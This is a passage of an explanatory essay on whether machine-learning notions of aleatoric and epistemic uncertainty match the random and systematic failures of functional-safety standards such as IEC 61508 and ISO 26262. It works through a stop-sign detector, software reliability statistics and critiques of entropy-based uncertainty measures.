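# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as counterparts of random and systematic failure in machine learning

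## Random and systematic failures in safety engineering

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with machines that could injure people if their electronics or software malfunctioned, such as the brakes of a car or the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Engineers sort these failures into two kinds. Random failures are hardware breakdowns that come at unpredictable times but at fairly steady rates, so engineers set a numerical limit on them and calculate whether a design stays within it. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or procedure, and engineers guard against them by working carefully. Machine learning has a similar-looking distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that remains however much training data a developer adds, and epistemic uncertainty, ignorance about which model is right. Some researchers have proposed matching aleatoric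 uncertainty with random failure and epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure, hoping that uncertainty measurements could serve as safety evidence. Whether that works depends a good deal on why safety engineers separated the two kinds of failure in the first place.

### Faults, failures and budgets

A car might use a neural network as its stop-sign detector. The network's developers fitted a very large set of adjustable numbers to labeled photographs instead of writing rules for recognizing signs. The detector receives an image from the forward camera and outputs whether a stop sign is in view, and the car brakes if the output is yes.

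IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, defines a failure as the loss of a unit's ability to provide a required function, or its operation in any way other than as required. The detector fails when it outputs "no sign" while a stop sign is in front of the car. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), following the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, defines a fault as the known or supposed cause of a change in a system's state that may later make the system fail. A cracked solder joint and a batch of mislabeled training photographs are both faults, and either can exist for years before it causes a failure. A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, limits the term to potential sources of physical injury or damage to health caused by malfunctioning behavior,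 as quoted in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). For the detector, the hazard is a car that enters a junction without stopping.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, which prevent or limit harm. Each level sets a range of tolerable failure probability and a set of required development measures. For a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand must be at least 10⁻² and below 10⁻¹ at SIL 1, and at least 10⁻⁵ and below 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. Functions that run continuously have a limit per hour instead, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 and from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. According to the book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the lower ends of these ranges mark the best reliability that anyone may claim under the standard.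 The car industry uses ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which adapts IEC 61508 and has its own four levels, A to D, with D the most stringent.

Engineers start with a target for the whole machine and work down to its parts. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If the accident requires two independent components to fail at once, their failure probabilities multiply; if either failure is enough, the probabilities roughly add. Engineers use this to give each component a failure budget, the maximum probability or rate of dangerous failure that the design allows it. The trade magazine Electronic Design calls this a dependability budget.

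The best-known such figure is for civil airliners, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate, one critical system has a probability of about 0.1 of failing catastrophically at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft carries many critical systems, so they do not consider the requirement excessive. As they quote it, the requirement excluded software faults.

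### Two kinds of failure, two kinds of evidence

*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, reproduces the definitions of random hardware failure and systematic failure from Part 4 of IEC 61508. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware. A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Any failure that is not a random hardware failure is systematic.

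ISO 26262 defines systematic failure in much the same way, according to the paraphrase in Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*. Its definition of random hardware failure differs slightly. As given in eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, it is a failure that may occur unpredictably at any time in a hardware element's life and that follows a probability distribution. This definition doesn't mention degradation, which matters when radiation flips a memory bit from 0 to 1, a common example. The chip has not degraded, and it works perfectly once something rewrites the bit. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, replied to Ladkin with the case of a few stray photons hitting a bit in memory, and called the IEC definition incomplete. The ISO wording covers such bit flips because the timing of each one is unpredictable but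 their rate can be measured with enough chips and time.

A missing requirement is one cause of systematic failure listed in Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*. If the specification for a car's stability software omits trailers, for example, every car of that model has the same gap. Replacing the control unit with a new one from the same factory doesn't fix it, and anyone can cause the failure by hitching up a trailer. Two notes to the IEC definition cover these points: repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and simulating the cause can induce the failure.

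The evidence for random and systematic failures differs because of what engineers can count. Hardware wears out through many mechanisms at different speeds, and parts vary in manufacture, so a large stock of equipment fails at a predictable rate even though engineers can't predict when each part will fail. They run many copies, count the failures and fit a rate λ. They usually assume that λ is constant, so the probability of a failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of one failure per million hours, a part has a probability of just under 1 percent of failing in a year of continuous use. Engineers then enter the rates into a fault tree and check whether the total meets the target.

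For design mistakes, there is no such stock to sample from. A company designs a given braking system once, and its next project differs in team, tools and task. Littlewood and Strigini show how little a good record helps by treating each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success and assuming no prior knowledge of that chance. After n successes in n projects, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful projects, there is still one chance in twelve that the eleventh fails, and the assumption that the projects are alike is generous.

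The standards therefore prescribe development techniques. Part 6 of ISO 26262 contains 75 for software, by the count of Salay and colleagues, with a strength of recommendation for each safety level. Independent parallel redundancy, for instance, has the strongest recommendation only at level D. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, writes that groups of experts compiled such lists from experience, and that nobody knows how to describe systematic failures with a probability model. In Schäbe's account, the measures keep systematic failures rare enough to neglect beside random ones, which keeps the failure-rate calculation valid. One of Schäbe's examples is a device exposed to the high voltage of a railway's traction supply. If nobody designed it to withstand that voltage, it fails at once, and the failure rate from the laboratory is useless.

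Manufacturers account for random and systematic failures separately. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, notes that the numerical hardware metrics exclude systematic failures. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, from the safety consultancy exida, traces the distinction to committee discussions about which failures the probability calculation should count. If that history is right, the distinction reflects what engineers thought worth modeling at least as much as a difference between the failures themselves.

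Some engineers doubt that random and systematic failures differ in nature. In the Analog Devices article, a semiconductor engineer questions whether a chip failure is still "random" once the maker has examined the returned part. The examination might often show that a wider track or denser metal at that spot would have prevented the failure, which sounds like a design matter. Measurement noise raises the same question. A depth camera with 10 mm of noise will sometimes place an object outside a protected zone when the object is really at its edge, and an engineer can calculate how often. That looks purely random, but the designer could have bought a sensor with 5 mm of noise, and a failure that a different design choice removes comes close to the definition of a systematic one. The engineer wonders whether random failures are simply those that would take an unpalatable design change to prevent,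 such as a move to a more expensive factory, and leaves the question open.

Systematic failures also have a random element, which further blurs their distinction from random failures. A design error has no effect until something triggers it, and Schäbe points out that the triggers come from the environment at random times. Ladkin says that "random" in IEC 61508 "means that your kit breaks", which does not match how statisticians use the word.

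### Whether software can have a failure probability

Software does not wear out. If a program fails in certain circumstances, it will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, until somebody changes the program. IEC 61508 recognizes random failures in hardware only, so it counts every software failure as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software failures can still be random, because the process that delivers inputs to a program may well be random even if the program's response to each input is fixed. It therefore rejects the conclusion, drawn by some engineers, that statistics does not apply to software.

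A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. If a program fails on exactly the inputs in a fixed set F, its probability of failure on demand under a profile P is P(F), the total probability of those inputs. A program can therefore have a probability of failure even if it is deterministic.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that engineers should demand such numbers, because it is unreasonable to exempt software in an industry that treats risk quantitatively. Some programmers had been reluctant. In a 1980 paper that Electronic Design quotes, Littlewood gave "I am paid to write reliable programs" as a typical reply from people who receive a budget for their component.

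Most of the 1993 paper concerns how small a failure probability anyone can demonstrate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the observer's probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of 1,000 more. For an even chance of a billion more, the testers need a billion hours without failure, which is over 100,000 years on one machine. An observer can start with more confidence, but if the test time is several orders of magnitude too short, that initial confidence has to be about as strong as the conclusion. Finding and fixing faults does not help enough either, because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed first and those that rarely cause failures remain. After the 40th failure of one command and control system, the total test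 time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times.

Two opposed groups used this to support their positions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe practitioners who think it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and believe that demanding them encourages self-delusion. Others cited the impossibility of proving 10⁻⁹ to defend DO-178B, the aviation software standard, which requires developers to show that they followed a process but not to demonstrate a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini accepted neither position. They wrote that good practice guarantees no particular failure rate, and that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability they can claim for a system built to a given SIL. They now put more weight on how much confidence a claim about failure probability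 deserves, and wanted to express doubt about the claim, which they called epistemic, as a probability too.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) reopen the dispute in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They criticize the usual model, a Bernoulli process in which each run of a program is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. They object that programs have memory. A program that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter can succeed 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without trouble and failed the following day. Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, that the software level a program meets does not imply a failure rate.

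Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake, because tests of a date-dependent program must sample the dates on which it will run. They find the coin-toss model reasonable for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands. They also cite the primary protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, adds that the examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. If so, they are no argument against the model where those conditions hold.

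The amount of testing needed can be calculated from the target probability of failure, p. If each demand fails with that probability, n independent demands all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 1 percent when n is about 4.6/p. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that follows this pattern. For 99 percent confidence, it lists 460 failure-free demands at SIL 1 and 460,000 at SIL 4. A laboratory with fast simulators might manage even 460,000 demands, but for continuous operation at SIL 4 the table lists 4.6 billion hours. Some supporters of statistical testing also criticize the annex. In a message included in Jones's reply in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin called it an insufficient and in some respects misleading guide.

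Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether software can have a failure probability. It can, and engineers have measured one for an undemanding target. But Daniels and Tudor are right that the figure holds only for one version of the program under one operational profile, and that measuring it requires knowing that profile well enough to sample from it. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change of profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behavior.

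### The stop-sign detector again

Both random and systematic failures are harder to manage in learned components. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives two reasons why camera-based perception will never be perfect. The image can be ambiguous, because the object is far away or the weather is bad, and the network is imperfect, because its training images had gaps or wrong labels or because it learned to rely on an accidental feature of the background. Some rate of error is therefore normal in the finished product. Salay and colleagues add that it may be impossible to write a complete specification for such a task. Developers can state partial rules, such as that a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, but the training examples have to supply the rest, and no set of examples is complete. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin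 (2024) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and that statistical evaluation, the obvious alternative, remains controversial for safety software. Standards committees have begun to write separate documents for AI.

When the hardware is working, every sign the detector misses counts as a systematic failure. Yet its developers expect some misses from the start and use test photographs to measure how often they occur, much as they would for random failures. Engineers usually fix a systematic failure by finding the mistake that caused it and redesigning the system to remove it. This is difficult for the detector because reviewers have no complete specification to check it against, so they often cannot find the mistake.

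## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and what each is relative to

The stop-sign detector's two sources of error, ambiguous images and an imperfect network, correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome, given the inputs, that remains however much training data a developer adds. A distant sign in fog may cover only a dozen pixels. If a red advertisement produces the same dozen pixels just as often, more training photographs won't help the detector distinguish the two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data or a better model can in principle reduce it. If the training photographs contained no snow, the detector's prediction for a sharp picture of a snowy sign may be uncertain, and adding photographs of other snowy signs would reduce that uncertainty.

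Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare flipping a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put 50 percent on each answer in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which means head, but not about the coin. The paper also calls aleatoric uncertainty "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty "systematic", which suggests a parallel with safety engineering.

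### Splitting the error

Let x be a camera image and y the fact of whether a stop sign is in view. Pairs of x and y occur in the world with some probability distribution that nobody knows. The risk R(h) of a predictor h is its average loss over that distribution, which is just its error rate if every mistake counts the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish three predictors:

- f\*, the Bayes predictor, gives the best answer that anyone who knew the distribution could give from the image alone.
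- h\* is the best predictor in the model class that the developer chose, for example all possible settings of the adjustable numbers in one design of network.
- ĥ is the predictor that training actually produces.

The risk of the trained network is then

R(ĥ) = R(f\*) + [R(h\*) − R(f\*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h\*)].

R(f\*) is the Bayes error, and it is aleatoric. The gap between h\* and f\* is the approximation error, which arises because the model class may not contain the best predictor. The gap between ĥ and h\* is the estimation error, which arises because the training data are limited. Both gaps are epistemic. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman's own names for them are "model uncertainty" for the gap between h\* and f\* and, confusingly, "approximation uncertainty" for the gap between ĥ and h\*.)

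Suppose the trained detector is wrong on 4 percent of images, the best network of that design on 1.5 percent, and the Bayes predictor on 1 percent. One percentage point of the error is aleatoric and three are epistemic, of which 0.5 is approximation error and 2.5 is estimation error. Training on more images reduces the estimation error. A more flexible network reduces the approximation error, but it usually needs more images to keep the estimation error from growing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that deep networks are flexible enough for the approximation error to be close to zero, so the main concern is estimation error, especially where data are sparse.

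The developer can measure only the 4 percent, because nobody knows f\* or h\*. The 4 percent is also an average over all images, but the car has to decide about a single image. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is and has little use for the test's average reliability.

### Bits of noise and bits of ignorance

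A single predicted probability can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty for one image. Someone who knows that a coin is fair puts 50 percent on heads, and so does someone who knows nothing about how the coin is weighted. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at how predictions vary across a set of plausible models. They usually get the set by training a network several times from different random starting points. Training takes a lot of computation, so the set often has only five to ten members, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022).

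The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for two equally likely ones. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M, information theory gives the identity

H(average of the p_m) = average of the H(p_m) + I(y; m).

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies measures aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one model removes all doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be noise, and that one averages over the models because nobody knows which to fix. The mutual information between the outcome and the model, I(y; m), measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the number of bits that seeing the outcome would be expected to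 reveal about which model is right.

Two models and two classes are enough to see how this works.

| Model A (sign / no sign) | Model B (sign / no sign) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 every time, so an engineer who saw only the average could not distinguish these cases. When both models give 50/50, both predictions represent the image as ambiguous, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. When one model gives a 100% probability of a sign and the other gives 0%, neither prediction includes any noise, and the whole bit comes from not knowing which model to trust. At 90/10 and 10/90, the noise in each prediction amounts to 0.47 bits, and the difference between the predictions accounts for the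 rest.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies it to the text that a language model generates before reaching an answer.

### How the line moves

Structural engineers questioned the two categories before machine learning researchers adopted them. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeler does not. Two competent modelers can therefore label the same uncertainty differently if they have chosen different models.

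A new sensor or data source has this effect. Suppose the car gets a digital map that lists every stop sign. With the camera alone, the foggy dozen pixels always carry 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. The camera and map together determine the right answer, so the aleatoric uncertainty falls to zero. But a network that has never trained with the map can't use it yet, so it starts with epistemic uncertainty instead. In general, extra features lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap along one feature and separate cleanly once a second feature is added. The noise of the depth camera in the previous section is likewise irreducible only for an engineer who has to use that camera.

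Changing the model class also moves the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A developer who fits a straight line to curved data will have some error left however much data they collect. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on language-model agents, describe two schools of thought about this error. Some researchers count it as aleatoric because unlimited data would not remove it while the developer keeps the straight line, and others count it as epistemic because a curve would remove it. In the stop-sign example, the two schools would classify the 0.5 points of approximation error differently, and the definitions at the start of this section fit both readings. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a developer who classifies the error as aleatoric may never look for a better model. For a safety argument, that is a good reason to count it as epistemic, as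 in the error split.

The choice of model can change how much uncertainty is classified as epistemic while leaving the total about the same. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing methods of estimating seismic hazard considers a site in the eastern United States. Analysts can treat earthquakes there as random events that occur at a constant rate across a region, or they can model individual faults whose number, positions and stress are unknown. So little is known about these faults that both models give about the same total uncertainty and average estimated hazard. But the fault model has much more epistemic uncertainty, because it replaces randomness with facts that the analysts don't know. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

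### Disagreement about what ignorance is

Even when the inputs and the model class are fixed, researchers disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. Training might, for example, rule out every model except the two that give 100/0 and 0/100. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if defined by how many plausible models are left. Other researchers define it by how far the input lies from the training data, so it depends on how many similar images the network has seen.

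Wimmer and colleagues set out properties that a sensible measure should have and show that the entropy measures lack some of them. A learner that knows nothing about the probability of a sign, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, should have the maximum epistemic uncertainty. Yet the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. The measure should also depend on the width of the range of plausible values and not on its position, but for evenly spread values the mutual information rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits when the range shifts from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85.

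Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct, but conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance. That seems right, and it also explains the puzzle about the two opposed models. Mutual information is how much a developer can expect to learn from one label for this input. One label settles the matter when the only candidates are "certainly a sign" and "certainly no sign", but it provides little information when every probability is still possible, even though there is far more left to learn. A developer choosing which photograph to label next may well want the mutual information, but a safety engineer asking how much the developer doesn't know probably wants a different measure.

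They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for aleatoric uncertainty, even if the data are very noisy. The subtraction therefore gives at best a lower limit on the noise.

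In their experiments on image classifiers, the estimates did not change as they should have. As the training set grew from 1 percent of the available images to all of them, the aleatoric estimate should have risen toward a fixed value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. In those cases, it can't have been measuring only uncertainty that more data leaves unchanged. When the researchers made the data noisier by lowering image resolution, for example to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

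Kirchhof and colleagues cite further experiments, by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for the same images had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates this closely correlated can hardly be measuring separate things. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) offer the milder reading that both numbers are inaccurate estimates made from limited data. On that reading, the correlations are a reason to distrust the estimates but give little evidence about whether the concepts are sound.

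Bickford Smith and colleagues nevertheless want to replace the concepts. They argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the entropy a model's predictions would have after unlimited training, and the current average entropy of a set of models. These quantities can be equal in special cases but generally differ. Even when Bickford Smith and colleagues calculated everything exactly in toy problems, the mutual information was sometimes far from the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring.

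Their alternative defines uncertainty relative to a decision, as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance if the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, and it is the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The stop-sign detector would need another measure. Suppose that missing a sign has a loss of 100 and braking for nothing has a loss of 1, and let p be the probability of a sign. Braking then has an expected loss of 1 − p, and driving on has an expected loss of 100p. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/101, so the detector is most uncertain when the probability of a sign is about 1 percent, where the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Entropy is highest at p = 1/2, but there the car should brake, and the expected loss is only 0.5.

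The reducible part of the uncertainty is then its present value minus its expected value after collecting unlimited data. Calculating this requires a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that one cannot tell from these quantities whether a model deserves trust, because they all come from the model's own predictions. Assessing that requires comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

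### Reducible by which data?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that measuring epistemic uncertainty by entropy contradicts defining it as the part that more training data removes. The proof uses a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin flip, J. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a separate coin flip, independent of J. For input 1, the label is J.

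For the label of input 1, the plausible models are "certainly heads" and "certainly tails", as in the 100/0 and 0/100 case above, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A million more training examples would leave it at 1 bit, because none of them contains any information about J. By the definition, then, this uncertainty is not epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, because someone who knew J would have no uncertainty. A single example with input 1 would remove it.

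Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. If the detector's photographs all come from a city where it never snows, another million from that city may not reduce its uncertainty about snowy signs. If a small fraction η of the training examples have input 1, more of the same data helps, but the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before the uncertainty falls much. For a condition that appears in one photograph in 100,000, that means something like 100,000 photographs.

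One possible reply is that epistemic uncertainty only has to be reducible in principle by some data, not necessarily by "more of the same data". Young anticipates this reply and accepts that it removes the contradiction, but it also makes reducibility depend on what data a developer can get. Young argues that common practice still follows the literal version, for instance when a system responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. The reply successfully defends the definition, which includes the words "in principle", but an engineer who learns that an uncertainty is reducible still has to work out which data would reduce it.

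Language-model agents make the question harder because they can gather information while they work, by conversing with users and using tools. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Given only those words, the uncertainty about the release date is irreducible and so aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and so epistemic. Following an argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Kirchhof and colleagues say that the uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, then aleatoric, and epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question. Such ambiguity is common, and they cite a finding that it affects 56 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. Training on more text would not resolve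 it, because only the user has the missing information.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still finds the distinction useful for agents, because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant, and a missing fact is a reason to look it up or defer to someone else. But the paper identifies at least three further sources of uncertainty that don't fit cleanly into either category. It also warns that when several agents agree, they may be repeating the same error because they share a training history.

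### What a relative distinction is good for

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wanted engineers to keep the distinction. Once an analyst has chosen a model, the distinction shows which uncertainties could still be reduced, which helps in deciding where to spend money. Kirchhof and colleagues concede much the same about training networks, where a developer has to choose which examples to label. Their related ICLR blog post, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, recommends keeping both words and stating exactly what they mean each time.

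Whether it matters if an uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on the decision. The National Academies panel gives the example of a bet on a coin flip. The uncertainty is aleatoric before the flip and epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person would accept the same odds both times. In nuclear safety, a report by the American laboratory PNNL mentions the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if the conclusions relevant to a decision stay the same under either label, and sets out to test whether they do.

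The label matters when new information could arrive in time to change a decision. In the panel's example, a building's owner may have to strengthen it if a later estimate of the earthquake hazard exceeds the legal limit. Strengthening a finished building is very expensive, while a lower estimate would save the owner little. The owner should therefore build more cautiously if research is likely to revise the estimate, even if today's average estimate is no higher. A car has similar choices on a smaller scale, since it can slow down and take another picture.

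Epistemic uncertainty can also make failures depend on each other, which Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider more important than its use in identifying which uncertainty can be reduced. Engineers estimate random quantities from data, so they are never quite sure of the probabilities. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building, where the wind is random but the engineers' model of it rests on limited historical records. If several components share an unknown of this kind, multiplying their failure probabilities, as is usual in a fault tree, gives the wrong result.

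Suppose a car has two stop-sign detectors and enters a junction without stopping only if both miss the sign. If engineers know that each detector misses 10 percent of signs, independently of the other, the probability that both miss is 1 percent. Now suppose the engineers don't know the miss rate. They think it is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, and is the same for both detectors because the same developer trained them. Each detector still has a 10 percent probability of missing a given sign, but the probability that both miss it is half of 0.2², or 2 percent, twice what the fault tree gives.

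## The argument for matching the two distinctions, and cases that do not fit

The matching thesis pairs aleatoric uncertainty with random failure and epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure. If it held, a developer could measure the noise and the ignorance in a network's predictions, set the noise against a failure budget, and use the ignorance to judge whether the development work had been thorough enough. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

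1. Random failures and aleatoric uncertainty are both irreducible, and a probability describes both.
2. Systematic failures and epistemic uncertainty both come from a defect that somebody could remove.
3. Therefore, evidence about aleatoric uncertainty is evidence about random failures, and evidence about epistemic uncertainty is evidence about systematic failures.

### Who holds which part

Most authors who come close to this argument make only part of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, call epistemic uncertainty "systematic" only in a parenthesis, and they are describing predictions, not equipment failures.

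Delseny and colleagues start from failures, which ISO 26262 treats as random or systematic in hardware but only as systematic in software. They argue that this doesn't suit machine learning, because learned models are stochastic by nature and so have random errors too. They add that if software standards took account of random errors, a model's specification should include its acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does. In *VEDLIoT*, which describes a European project on deep learning for small connected devices, Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) also reject the assumption that software has only systematic faults.

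Delseny and colleagues come close to the first premise when they describe random errors as having uncertainty that cannot be reduced further, with radiation-induced bit flips as an example. But they translate random and systematic errors into machine learning terms as variance and bias. Bias comes from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance from sensitivity to small changes in the training data. In the error split of the previous section, bias corresponds roughly to approximation error and variance to estimation error, both of which are epistemic. Variance can't be the counterpart of aleatoric uncertainty, because more training data reduces it. For consistency with the rest of their paper, Delseny and colleagues also replace "failure" with "error" when they quote ISO 26262, and this makes a broken chip and a scattered measurement sound more alike than they are.

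*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest link between aleatoric uncertainty and random failure. It describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, without the driver having to watch the road. It classes uncertainty about whether the brakes will fail or a pedestrian will appear in the lane as aleatoric. However, its example of epistemic uncertainty is the exact diameter of the wheels just after the car starts, which has nothing to do with systematic failure.

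*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) connects the two vocabularies through a network's average loss. If every wrong classification counts as 1 and every correct one as 0, the average loss under the network's operational profile is the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. The paper then divides this loss into aleatoric and epistemic parts, along the same lines as Hüllermeier and Waegeman. This links both uncertainties to one failure probability, but it does not match one to random failure and the other to systematic failure.

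Bruce Hunter argued briefly for the systematic side of the match in the mailing-list exchange that includes Ladkin's *Failure Modes in ML* (2019). He argued that failures of learned systems fit the IEC definition of a systematic failure because they have a deterministic link to a cause: the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin doubted that the link was deterministic, given the rounding errors in trillions of calculations. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) also relates kinds of uncertainty to sources of failure, but it uses "systematic errors" for errors that come from choosing the wrong type of model, such as fitting a straight line to curved data, and lists these separately from epistemic uncertainty.

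### Irreducible in what sense?

More training data can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but engineers routinely reduce random failures with sturdier parts, better cooling and spare components.

The failure rate of chips over time follows a "bathtub curve", high at first, then low and flat during their useful life, and high again as they wear out. The engineer in the Analog Devices article suggests that the early failures could be blamed on a factory that did not track down root causes, which would make them systematic. Under IEC 61508, manufacturing processes should also have a record of use, so that the maker has had time to find the weak points. That leaves the failures in the flat middle as candidates for true randomness, though the engineer has doubts about those too.

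Werling and colleagues reason that collecting more data will not make a brake failure less likely. That is also true of systematic failures. If a car's stability software does not account for trailers, a million more kilometers of driving records will not make it safer to tow one until somebody changes the software. The uncertainty is aleatoric only if data can't help *predict* the failure. This is doubtful for brakes, because a workshop that recorded pad wear and fluid pressure could probably predict many brake failures.

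The other half of the first premise, that a probability describes both random failures and aleatoric uncertainty, is correct but doesn't set them apart from systematic failures, which also have a probability because inputs reach a program at random. The detector from the previous section was wrong on 4 percent of images, and 1 percentage point of that was aleatoric. If every image counts as a demand, its probability of failure on demand is 0.04, and the failure budget has to cover all of it. The aleatoric point is still useful to know because it is the lowest error rate that any amount of training could reach with that camera. A developer with a budget of 0.005 would learn from it that the car needs another sensor. But it isn't the rate of random failures, because under IEC 61508 all 4 points are systematic as long as the hardware works.

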